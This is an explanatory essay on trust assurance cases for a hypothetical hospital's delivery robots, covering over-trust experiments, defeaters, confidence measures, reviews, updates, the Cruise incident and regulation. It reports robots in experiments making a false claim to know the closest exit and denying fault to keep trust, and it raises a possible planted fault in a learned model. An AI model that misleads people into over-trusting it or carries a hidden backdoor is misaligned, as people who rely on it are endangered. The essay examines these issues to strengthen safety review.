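A person who follows a robot into a blocked room is in danger whatever her reason, but the reason affects the remedy. If she followed because she saw no alternative, she needs a clearer exit sign more than a lesson about robots' limitations. Similarly, a patient who stands still while a robot passes may have nowhere else to go, so the hospital can't count her behavior as evidence of trust.

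According to the Georgia Tech Research Institute, people in earlier simulations without a realistic emergency did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. Wagner argues in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* that results from simulated emergencies need support from real-world experiments. The hospital could test nurses cheaply at a computer, but it should repeat at least some of the trials on a ward at a busy time.

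### Manners, attention and excuses

A robot's manners may change how often people follow its advice without making that advice more accurate. In *How a Robot's Social Credibility Affects Safety Performance?*, Holthaus, Menon and Amirabdollahian had 30 people solve Sudoku puzzles while a robot warned them about household hazards, such as an oven left on. The warnings were the same for everyone, but the robot's manners differed. With half the participants, it approached from the front and said "Excuse me?" With the others, it passed too close, interrupted from behind and said "Hey!"

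People tended to respond more to the polite robot, but the difference was not statistically significant. Salehi Fathabadi cites this study as showing that social credibility directly affects safety performance, but the study does not support so strong a conclusion. Every warning called for action, so the study could detect only under-reliance. People might have obeyed the polite robot just as readily when it was wrong.

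In a similar test, reported in *Cognitive Trust in HRI*, Manor, Cohen and colleagues (2025) had 80 students search outdoors with a remotely controlled robot dog for cubes that helped them crack a code. The dog either found useful cubes or mostly failed. It also either followed the student, celebrating her finds and hanging its head at her failures, or ignored her. Each student then solved nine visual puzzles after seeing the dog's suggested answers, five of which were wrong.

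Among students whose dog had searched badly, those with an attentive dog copied more of its wrong answers. The researchers found no difference between these students and those whose dog had searched well. Questionnaires showed the same pattern, and in interviews 68% of the students with an attentive but incompetent dog reported high trust. One said that it "made me feel that I could count on it". Even when questionnaires and behaviour agree, people's trust may not match the robot's competence.

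The evidence on copying is fairly weak. The difference between the two groups with an incompetent dog was only just significant (*p* = 0.05), and skill at finding cubes is little indication of skill at puzzles. Manor and colleagues suggest that attentive gestures could help maintain a warehouse worker's trust in a robotic arm that makes occasional errors. In a trust assurance case, such gestures should count as a hazard unless tests show that they don't make workers less likely to notice the errors.

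*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment closer to the invented hospital's situation. Participants in an online game chose between sending a robot to deliver medicine and steering it themselves. A successful robot delivery earned 50 points, a failed one lost 100, and steering always earned 30. The robot succeeded 75% of the time, so sending it earned an average of 12.5 points. It would have needed to succeed about 87% of the time to match steering.

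The researchers fitted a model to 16 people's choices to classify each participant's trust as high or low. In the high state, people sent the robot on every simple delivery and 91% of complicated ones, which counted as over-reliance under the study's scoring. The scoring left out the effort of steering, which may have given people a reason to send the robot. After each failure, the robot gave one of four kinds of message.

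| Message after a failure | Chance that high trust stays high | Chance that low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of fault | 88% | 0% |
| Short explanation | 83% | 0% |
| Long explanation | 74% | 10% |
| Apology and promise | 67% | 4% |

With so few people, some of these differences could be due to chance. Mangalindan and colleagues describe denial as the most effective way to prevent a loss of trust, though they advise against it when the robot is at fault. But trust in this robot was already too high. If the aim is to match trust to the robot's reliability, the apology may have been the best response after a failure for people with high trust, because it preserved the least trust.

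*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) found that a robot's expressive responses to its errors in construction-style tasks improved people's feelings about the interaction but only partly restored their belief in its reliability. That is reasonable if the robot hasn't become more reliable. The study recommends that robots ask for human confirmation after repeated errors. The hospital could have a nurse confirm the room number after two failed deliveries, but it would have to check that she wasn't just agreeing with the robot. In *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), a healthcare robot contradicted a person's memory, and many participants were likely to follow it even when they suspected a malfunction, whether it communicated with high or low transparency.

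### Assurances aimed at users

*I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right* (Israelsen, 2017) defines an assurance as any property or behaviour of an artificial agent that raises or lowers a user's trust. This is much broader than the international standard's definition, since even a pleasant voice counts.

Israelsen describes a cycle in which an assurance changes the user's trust, the user acts on that trust, and the agent responds with further actions and assurances. His example is an unmanned vehicle trying to escape a pursuer on a road network. The operator doesn't know in detail how the vehicle makes decisions, but can ask how confident it is and tell it to be more cautious. If the vehicle reports a 40% chance of escape, the operator should trust its plan less and perhaps change it. In that case the assurance succeeds by lowering trust, which is also the purpose of the hospital's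 amber light.

Israelsen also observes that many researchers design explanations and other assurances without formally considering trust, so it is unclear how well these work. Later evidence is mixed. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) describes research in which hedged wording made people less likely to accept an AI system's answers but no more accurate. Confidence scores led people to accept high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones, but their decisions didn't improve because the cases where the AI had low confidence were also hard for them. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) cites a finding that fuller explanations in clinical decision support could increase both trust and over-reliance.

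The hospital can avoid part of this problem by telling nurses to keep patients clear of the robot whenever an amber light is on. A nurse then doesn't have to judge whether the robot is about to go wrong, which she might be unable to do. For example, low sun that confuses the robot's camera may dazzle her too.

### What a proof about trust would cover

Salehi Fathabadi thinks people often distrust safe robots because proofs of safety don't reach them in a form they can use. A hospital administrator can't read the output of a theorem prover. Train operators may override a verified system because they don't understand its decisions. She wants software to translate proofs into evidence suited to each audience, and verification tools to check trust properties alongside safety.

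Her evidence for the divide is weaker than her examples. She cites surveys in which only 44% of people felt comfortable with businesses using AI and 91% of organisations doubted they were prepared to use it safely, but neither figure is about robots with verified safety. The experiments above also suggest that too much trust can be as serious a problem as too little.

Her definition of a trustworthy action requires it to be explainable, predictable and safe. For the hospital, "predictable" might mean that a robot signals every turn two seconds in advance, and "explainable" that it displays a reason in ten words or fewer. Engineers could probably prove both properties for a model of the control software, but they still wouldn't know whether nurses notice the signal or understand the reason.

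Salehi Fathabadi's suggestion to base these properties on behaviours that correlate with human trust is risky, as the robot dog shows. Its attentive behaviour increased trust, and engineers could perhaps prove that it always followed its partner and celebrated her finds. A harmless dog that gave wrong answers might then satisfy the definition. Salehi Fathabadi does list calibration among the things researchers need to formalise, so her proposal would be better if it selected behaviours that help people tell right signals from wrong ones.

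The hospital could divide the work between a proof and a trial. Engineers would prove that the light turns amber within half a second whenever the monitor stops or detects that the robot has left its domain. The trial would show that nurses keep patients clear of an amber robot at least 95% of the time. Together, these results would support the claim about the nurses, on the explicit assumption that the nurses in the trial are representative of those on the wards. The conclusion would be no more certain than the trial, but the engineers would not have to test the light's logic on people.

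Telling nurses about the proof may not affect them much. Weerawardhana and colleagues asked another 50 people to rate six ways a robot might persuade them to obey, including a proof-like guarantee. In the fire scenario, 12 people gave the top rating to repeating the instruction and seven gave it to the guarantee, although the guarantee had the highest average rating. The study measured what people thought would persuade them, so it doesn't show whether a real proof would help them make better decisions.

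### Telling whether a picture informs or persuades

The same uncertainty applies to the 2022 proposal's pictures of a robot's next movements. A picture might help a supervisor notice that a robot will pass too close to a bed, but a polished 3D scene might also make her feel that someone has checked the route.

An experiment with spoken or written reasons suggests that this danger is real. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, had 240 people move through a simulated office with a robot that first took them on a needlessly long route. In the emergency that followed, a crowd ran one way and the robot pointed the other. When the robot only invited people to follow it, 22% did. When it added "because I am a robot", which explains nothing, 25% did. When it claimed to know the closest exit, 44% did, even though both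 exits were equally far away.

In an earlier experiment where the robot gave no message, about 12% of people followed it. The difference between that and the 25% who followed it after an empty explanation was not statistically significant, so the effect of an empty explanation remains uncertain. The claim about the closest exit clearly persuaded people to follow the robot, although it was false. But since both exits were equally good, the experiment couldn't show whether any message helped people choose well.

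To find out whether pictures help supervisors judge a robot's plans, the hospital would need to show them both safe and unsafe plans. It could randomly assign nurses to three groups. One group sees only the corridor and the robot. Another also sees a realistic picture of the robot's planned path. The third sees an equally polished picture of a typical delivery, which contains no information about the plan being judged. Each nurse approves or stops 20 plans, half of which would take the robot within 25 centimetres of a bed, when it must stay at least 40 centimetres away. The bed is empty, and the researchers explain afterwards that the third group's pictures were generic.

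These invented results show the difference.

| What nurses see | Safe plans approved | Unsafe plans approved |
|---|---|---|
| No picture | 85% | 60% |
| Generic picture | 93% | 72% |
| Actual plan, if the picture informs | 95% | 30% |
| Actual plan, if the picture only persuades | 93% | 72% |

If the picture informs nurses, they approve fewer unsafe plans without stopping many more safe ones. If it only persuades them, approval of both safe and unsafe plans rises about as much as it does with the generic picture. The researchers should also ask nurses to mark where the robot will go before it moves. A nurse who has understood the picture should do this more accurately than one who hasn't seen it.

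The researchers need about 97 independent judgements per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in approval of unsafe plans from 60% to 40%. Cautious nurses will approve fewer plans than trusting ones, so ten judgements by one nurse aren't independent. If the correlation between judgements by the same nurse is 0.2, then 40 nurses judging ten unsafe plans each would provide the equivalent of about 143 independent judgements, which is enough.

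Further trials should use inaccurate pictures. If the map puts a bed 15 centimetres from its true position, the picture may show a gap of 40 centimetres when the real gap will be 25. A nurse watching the corridor could notice this, but one watching the screen might not. If nurses with pictures approve more of these plans than nurses without them, the hospital should turn the pictures off whenever the supervisor can see the robot directly.

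## Reviewing the case and keeping it valid after changes

The managers of the hypothetical hospital now have test results, logs and trials with nurses, arranged under a set of claims. Someone who didn't write the case should judge whether this evidence is good enough to let the robots onto the wards. The managers also need rules for when to review the case again, because the robots, the wards and the staff will change.

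### How a reviewer reads the case

The reviewer should start with the claim's wording, because a badly worded claim can be true even if the robots are dangerous. The regulator's claim counts a contact as injurious only if a clinician records an injury. If a robot bumps a patient an hour before she goes home and the bruise appears the next day, nobody records it. The managers could fix this by phoning every patient a robot has touched.

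Next, the reviewer repeats the managers' search for missing sub-claims. Suppose a robot carrying lunch drips soup along the corridor, and a patient slips on it ten minutes later. The robot didn't touch her, startle her or get in her way, so the patients' claim needs another sub-claim about what the robots leave behind.

Evidence has to match the claims it supports. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group advises authors to justify any difference between the conditions in which they collected evidence and the conditions in the claim. Competent people should have compiled the evidence, and a reviewer should be able to trace it to its source. The group also distinguishes a valid argument from a sound one. If the hospital's conclusion follows from its sub-claims but one sub-claim is untested, the argument may be valid but the case is not yet sound.

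Finally, the reviewer traces each assumption upwards to find everything that depends on it. The hospital's robots use a map to stay on their routes, the monitor uses it to predict turns, and the status light uses it to detect when a robot has left its operating domain. These uses appear in separate branches of the diagram, but one outdated map could undermine all of them. The stop controller would still work, because it doesn't use the map. In a case as large as DRIVE's, with 121 assumptions, a reviewer might start with those that support the most claims or guard against the worst injuries.

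### Three defeaters

A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, its evidence or a step in the argument. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the evidence doesn't support the claim, though the claim may still be true.

*Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes recording why someone raised each defeater, what they were assuming and how much harm it could do. Reviewers should also record why they dismissed a defeater, so others can check their reasoning. These shortened cards for the hospital are invented.

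| Defeater | Why the reviewer raised it | Possible harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The range sensor misses people lying on the floor. | The supplier tested it only with people standing up. | A robot runs into a patient who has fallen. | Confirmed. The sensor detected a dummy lying flat in only 4 of 20 trials. |
| Robots with worn brakes need more than 40 centimetres to stop. | All 300 braking tests used new brake pads. | A robot stops too late. | Answered. In 100 tests with worn pads, the longest stop was 38 centimetres. |
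| The learned model contains a planted fault. | The supplier won't disclose who could change the training data. | A robot gives medicine to the wrong person. | Unresolved. |

The defeater about the sensor is rebutting, because it shows that assumption A1 is false. The hospital has to fit a second sensor near the floor and then repeat the tests, since more tests with people standing up wouldn't help. If the new sensor never misses the dummy in 299 trials, the managers can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of people lying in that position. They also have to check that it doesn't make the robots brake for dropped towels.

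The defeater about the brakes is undercutting because it showed only that the tests hadn't covered worn brakes, not that worn brakes were too weak. The 100 new tests support a claim that fewer than 3% of stops with worn pads are too long. If the managers want stronger evidence, they need more tests. They also need to add a claim that the hospital replaces the pads on time, supported by maintenance records.

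Testing can't rule out a planted fault, and the stop controller and the monitor wouldn't catch every effect of one. A robot might follow the right route and still unlock its medicine drawer for the wrong person. The managers could restrict the robots to delivering linen and meals until the supplier allows an inspection. If they accept the risk instead, they should state it in the case and name the person who accepted it.

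### Assurance 2.0 and numbers for confidence

Bloomfield and Rushby's framework, introduced in *Assurance 2.0* (2020), makes the search for defeaters a central part of an assurance case. Its standard for accepting a claim is indefeasibility, which roughly means that reviewers have looked for doubts thoroughly enough to expect that no new information would overturn their conclusion. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes three complementary perspectives in the framework. The positive perspective covers support for the claim, the negative covers defeaters, and the residual covers remaining doubts.

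Assurance 2.0 also recommends making nearly every step of the argument deductive, so that a claim must be true if everything under it is true. The hospital's argument that a robot stops before reaching a person is already deductive, because it only compares two distances. The uncertainty is then mostly in the evidence, such as whether 300 braking tests are enough to support the claimed stopping distance. This makes the case easier to review, because a vague argument can hide doubts in every step.

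Assurance 2.0 weighs evidence using confirmation measures, which compare how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. Suppose good brakes have a 95% chance of passing all 300 tests. Brakes that fail 1% of the time would have about a 5% chance, so a perfect result is about 19 times as likely with good brakes. A supplier's letter praising the brakes might be 99% likely if they are good and 90% likely if they are bad, so it is very weak evidence.

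Combining such judgements into one number for the whole case is much more controversial. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) cites a study by Graydon and Holloway, who concluded that methods for quantifying confidence "require further validation" before they are used to help decide whether to field a critical system. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that they apply probabilities conservatively, and only to cases that reviewers have already judged valid and sound. They also accept that the absolute numbers for higher-level claims mean little and are useful only for comparisons.

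For example, suppose the hospital's managers are 99% confident in each of the 14 second-level claims under P1 to P6. A cautious rule is to add up the doubts, which gives 14% doubt, or 86% confidence overall. If the managers merged the claims into seven broader ones and still felt 99% confident in each, overall confidence would rise to 93%, even though they had only edited the document.

Counting defeaters has a similar problem. One proposal expresses confidence as the number of resolved defeaters out of the total. For the hospital, that would be two out of three once the new floor sensor passed its tests. If someone added seven trivial defeaters and resolved them all, the score would rise to nine out of ten, but the planted fault would be just as worrying. *Defeater Cards* warns about such "confidence-inflating" defeaters and says people can manipulate numerical measures to create an illusion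 of rigour.

Numbers are still useful for deciding what to work on. If most of the doubt comes from the floor sensor, the hospital should test the sensor before running more braking tests. But the final decision should depend on a written list of the remaining doubts. According to *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby argue that no single measurement can capture confidence.

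### Arguing for a conclusion already chosen

The main criticism of assurance cases is that their authors usually know the conclusion before they start. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Contractors and officials had completed the aircraft's safety case the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who led the official review, found that most of the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for about 30 years. They treated the safety case as paperwork and missed the danger it should have revealed.

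The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group quoted Haddon-Cave's broader complaint that safety cases tend to "give the answer that the customer or designer wants". Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued that certification should therefore try to show that a system is unsafe. A team that has to show a robot is safe will look for successful tests, and can find plenty even if the robot is dangerous.

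A trust assurance case is probably even more vulnerable to this bias. By the time anyone writes one, the hospital may have paid for 20 robots and told its staff that they are coming. Its managers then want the robots to be safe, and they also want the nurses to believe that the robots are safe.

The working group largely accepts the criticism but doesn't think it is a reason to abandon assurance cases. It points out that a case can succeed without supporting its top claim, as the hospital's case would if it showed that the robots were not yet safe enough. The group also worries that looking only for danger would replace a positive bias with a negative one. It proposes that authors look equally hard for favourable and unfavourable evidence, either in a single case or in separate "safe" and "unsafe" cases, like the two sides in a trial.

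This is a good reply in principle, but how well it works depends on who writes the unfavourable part. A supplier's engineers are unlikely to criticise their own robot as hard as an outsider would. The hospital could pay a separate team to look for defeaters and have it report directly to the decision-maker. The decision-maker must also be free to refuse the robots, or even an excellent "unsafe" case would be useless.

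No published experiment seems to compare people's decisions with and without an assurance case. Supporters can cite cases that revealed problems, and critics can cite the Nimrod, but neither shows what people would have decided from the same evidence in another format. A direct test would give two groups of reviewers the same evidence about a flawed robot, with an assurance case for only one group, and count how many in each group approved the robot.

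*Service Dependability with Continuously Revised Assurance Cases by Multiple Stakeholders* (2015) provides some weak evidence about who makes a good reviewer. The people who developed, operated and used a service reviewed one another's cases. The operator found several faults in the developer's evidence, and that review led to ten revisions. The review of the operator's case led to only two, and the users couldn't identify any weaknesses in it. The researchers attributed the difference to expertise.

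This is a problem for a trust case, because the people whose trust the hospital wants may be the least able to find flaws in the case. But this was only one small study, and patients and nurses know things that engineers don't. A nurse is unlikely to find a mistake in a braking calculation, but she would know that patients' families sit on the corridor floor during visiting time. The hospital should ask her how people use the corridor instead of asking her to review the whole diagram.

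### Language models as authors and reviewers

Assurance cases are slow to write and check. Chen, Deng and Du (2023) note in *Trusta* that a typical case for an air traffic control system can run to more than 500 pages, with 400 supporting documents. They built a tool that uses language models to divide claims into sub-claims and suggest formulas for them. In their comparison, cases written by ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4 and PaLM 2 were 50% to 80% similar to cases written by people.

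That figure is a poor guide to current models, which are far more capable. More importantly, similarity doesn't measure quality. A draft could match 80% of a human-written case but omit the one sub-claim that would have prevented an injury. Another draft could match less of it because it includes a hazard the human author missed.

The formulas may be the more useful part of the tool, because ordinary software can check them. If someone raised the hospital robots' speed limit to 1.2 metres per second, the braking distance would be about 58 centimetres. That is more than the 50 centimetres of warning in assumption A1, so the software would report a contradiction. Chen and colleagues say that in industrial examples their tool quickly found subtle problems that manual inspection typically misses. People still have to check that each formula means the same as the sentence it came from.

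Researchers have also used language models to look for defeaters. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) explores whether models can review a whole case, which it says earlier work had not tried. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) addresses the need to sort good machine-written defeaters from bad ones. A model can easily produce 200 objections to the hospital's case, and a tired reviewer might dismiss the only important one along with the rest.

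A model could be a valuable second reviewer if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose a human reviewer finds 12 flaws in the hospital's case and a model finds 10, with six in common. Together they find 16. The model found half of the human's 12, so if the two work independently, it probably found about half of all the flaws. That suggests about 20 flaws in total, with four still undiscovered. If the two tend to overlook the same flaws, more than four remain. This is more likely if the same model writes and reviews the case.

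Even an accurate machine-written safety case may not show that people understand the system. A good case used to be evidence that its authors did, because they couldn't have written it otherwise. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (August 2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues warn that AI-generated documents and pressure to work faster are weakening this link. They propose that decision-makers write a statement of their own understanding, structured as a small assurance case.

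The statement covers the decision, how the decision-maker has framed it, the system in its surroundings and the argument for its safety. For each of these, the decision-maker should be able to explain, reason, predict, challenge and revise. For example, a hospital manager might have to predict that the robots will slow to 0.5 metres per second and stay out of narrow corridors if the alarm system disconnects. The manager also lists what she doesn't understand and whether it matters.

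Barrett and colleagues also ask whether the simplifications in the argument are "true enough" for the decision. The hospital's formula for braking distance is true enough on a dry floor but dangerously wrong on a wet one, so a manager who knows only the formula doesn't understand the brakes well enough.

The researchers tried their method on a fictional robotics company's decision about whether to let an AI coding agent write its product code, and on the argument of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They found they could apply the method, and doing so led them to change the decision, the system and the safety argument. They devised tests of a decision-maker's understanding but did not run them, so the study doesn't show whether reviewers usually understand the cases they approve, or whether the statements would improve their decisions.

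### What a change reopens

A case can also become wrong after a careful reviewer has approved it. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that many AI applications depend on another company's model, which may change without the application owner's control or even notice. The paper offers reusable templates for claims, arguments and evidence, and a pattern for managing updates and redeployment. Its approach links claims to continuing measurements and updates the case as results come in.

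The hospital's robots already slow down or stop when certain measurements cross a threshold, but after a change, people have to review the argument and decide which parts they still believe. If the managers have recorded what each claim depends on, they can review only the parts affected by the change. The following examples are invented.

| Change | What the managers reopen | What can usually stand |
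|---|---|---|
| The supplier replaces model version 3.2 with 3.3. | Distance from doorways, refusal of dangerous instructions, the rate of false alarms, and whether nurses can still predict the robots | Braking tests and the proof of the stop controller's logic |
| The robots start working on a children's ward. | The operating domain, sensor tests, the injury estimate, staff training, and the agreement with patients' representatives | Braking tests, if the floor and loads are similar |
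| A robot injures a patient. | The claim that the injury contradicts, the assumptions that failed, and every other claim that depends on them | Claims that don't depend on any of those assumptions |

An update can affect the nurses' claim even if it makes the robots safer. Suppose version 3.2 always waited at the pharmacy corner, while version 3.3 waits only if it detects someone. A nurse who is used to walking in front of the waiting robot may now step out while it is moving. The managers should therefore repeat the technical tests and some of the trials with nurses.

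The templates include a comparative type of argument. Developers often argue that an AI system is no worse than a baseline, but Lee and colleagues note that the baseline may be a human or automated system that nobody formally certified. The hospital could argue that version 3.3 is no worse than 3.2, but this helps only if the case for 3.2 was good.

Comparing each version only with the one before it also lets small losses accumulate. If the managers accept a 5% rise in the estimated injury rate at each update, ten updates could raise the rate by 63%. They should compare each new version with the last one that had a full review, and set a limit on the total change.

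After an injury, the managers also need to find out why the hazard hadn't shown up in their evidence. Suppose a robot hits a child who was crouching to tie his shoe. If all the engineers' test dummies represented standing adults, fixing the sensor's blind spot is not enough. Other tests that used those dummies may be misleading too, including tests on wards where nothing has gone wrong.

Lee and colleagues propose a registry that preserves approved versions of each case. An investigator could use it to see which claims and assumptions the hospital accepted at the time of the accident. The paper's case study is an AI system that evaluates government tenders, so it doesn't show how well the templates work for a robot.

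### When a developer leaves something out

Reviewing an incident is much harder if the developer isn't candid about it. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, which was supposed to be a safe response to a collision, and dragged her about 6 metres.

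Cruise employees knew about the dragging when they met regulators the next day. They played a video of the accident but didn't mention the dragging. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate later concluded that the employees had meant to show the dragging through the video rather than describe it, and that internet problems had probably kept some regulators from seeing it clearly. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the vehicles were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. In November 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report to federal investigators and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following month.

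The omission was an undercutting defeater for anything regulators had accepted on Cruise's word, although it didn't prove that the company's other safety data were wrong. Nearly every assurance case depends on the developer reporting unfavourable results, but authors seldom write this assumption down.

A record of 300,000 robot-hours without a reported injury supports the hospital's target only if the supplier reports every injury. If the supplier reports half of them, the same record supports a limit of two injuries per 100,000 hours, and if it reports a tenth, the limit is ten. A reviewer who has discovered one serious omission has little basis for choosing among these figures.

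The hospital can rely less on the supplier's honesty. The robots could send their logs to the hospital and the supplier at the same time, and managers could compare the logs with patients' medical records. The contract could require the supplier to describe in words the worst known facts about an incident within 24 hours, even if nobody asks. A supplier that promptly reports its own failures gives reviewers some reason to believe its favourable reports too.

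### What the law and standards require

As of December 2026, none of the main laws and standards for robots appears to require a trust assurance case. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, does require a safety case. It is mainly for vehicles that drive without human supervision, and requires a structured argument, evidence, independent assessment and continued monitoring. The hospital could use this approach, but wouldn't have to follow the standard unless a law or contract made it binding.

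The European Union's Machinery Regulation replaces a 2006 directive from 20 January 2027. The regulation requires manufacturers to assess risks, meet a list of health and safety requirements and prepare technical documentation. These documents could supply much of the evidence for a safety case, but the regulation doesn't require the argument that connects them to a top-level claim.

Some of the regulation's requirements are close to those of a trust assurance case. Where relevant, a machine with self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy has to communicate to operators, in a way they can understand, what it plans to do and why. Its safety software has to make it possible to record data about safety-related decisions, which the manufacturer keeps for a year. The regulation doesn't require a trial to test whether operators then rely on the machine to the right degree.

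An outside body must take part in the assessment if a safety function depends on machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". This requirement would probably cover a stop controller that kept learning on the wards, but not the hospital's controller, whose logic is fixed. The wording is less clear about a learned controller that stopped training before delivery.

The regulation also defines a "substantial modification" as a change that the manufacturer didn't plan, that creates or increases a risk, and that requires certain new protective measures. If the hospital fitted taller linen cages and then had to add weights to stop the robots tipping over, the change might meet this definition and give the hospital a manufacturer's legal duties. A model update that the supplier had planned would not meet the definition, even though it should reopen much of the trust assurance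 case.

The EU's AI Act will affect robots mostly through machinery law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in July, exempted machinery from direct application of most of the act's requirements for high-risk systems. The European Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on them. If the Commission carries this requirement over fully, machinery law will come closer to requiring calibrated trust, but it still won't require a trust case.

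In an article for KAN, a German commission on workplace safety and standards, Adler and Klaes recommended that regulations specify the essential claims at the top of an assurance case and leave most of the details to developers. This would suit new kinds of robots, because detailed rules written with earlier designs in mind may not fit them. But regulators would need enough expertise to judge each argument.

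International robot standards mainly set requirements for design and testing. ISO 10218:2025 is the first major revision of the industrial robot standard since 2011, according to Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* (2025). The new edition adds cybersecurity requirements and robot classes with their own safety requirements and test methods. It relies on risk assessment and verification and doesn't appear to require a safety case. The standard covers only industrial settings, as DIN's *Robotics* (2024) explains, so it wouldn't apply to the hospital's wards.

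The service robot standard, ISO 13482, is a better fit. In June 2026, ISO was approving the final draft of a new edition to replace the 2014 one. The draft covers professional service robots and physical contact with people but excludes medical applications, so the hospital would have to establish whether delivering medicines counts as a medical application.

Humanoid robots have even less coverage. A 2025 report from IEEE, an engineering association, found that the current framework was not designed for them, partly because most robot standards assume a machine that stays upright without actively balancing. ISO is developing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that must balance actively, including two-legged ones. It was a committee draft in June 2026. Novanta, a company that takes part in the work, gives a three-year timeline starting in July 2025 in *how global safety standards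 for humanoid robotics are being built*. The draft excludes workplaces open to the public. A hospital that replaced its delivery robots with humanoids would also need a new argument for its stop controller, because cutting the power to a balancing robot can make it fall on someone.
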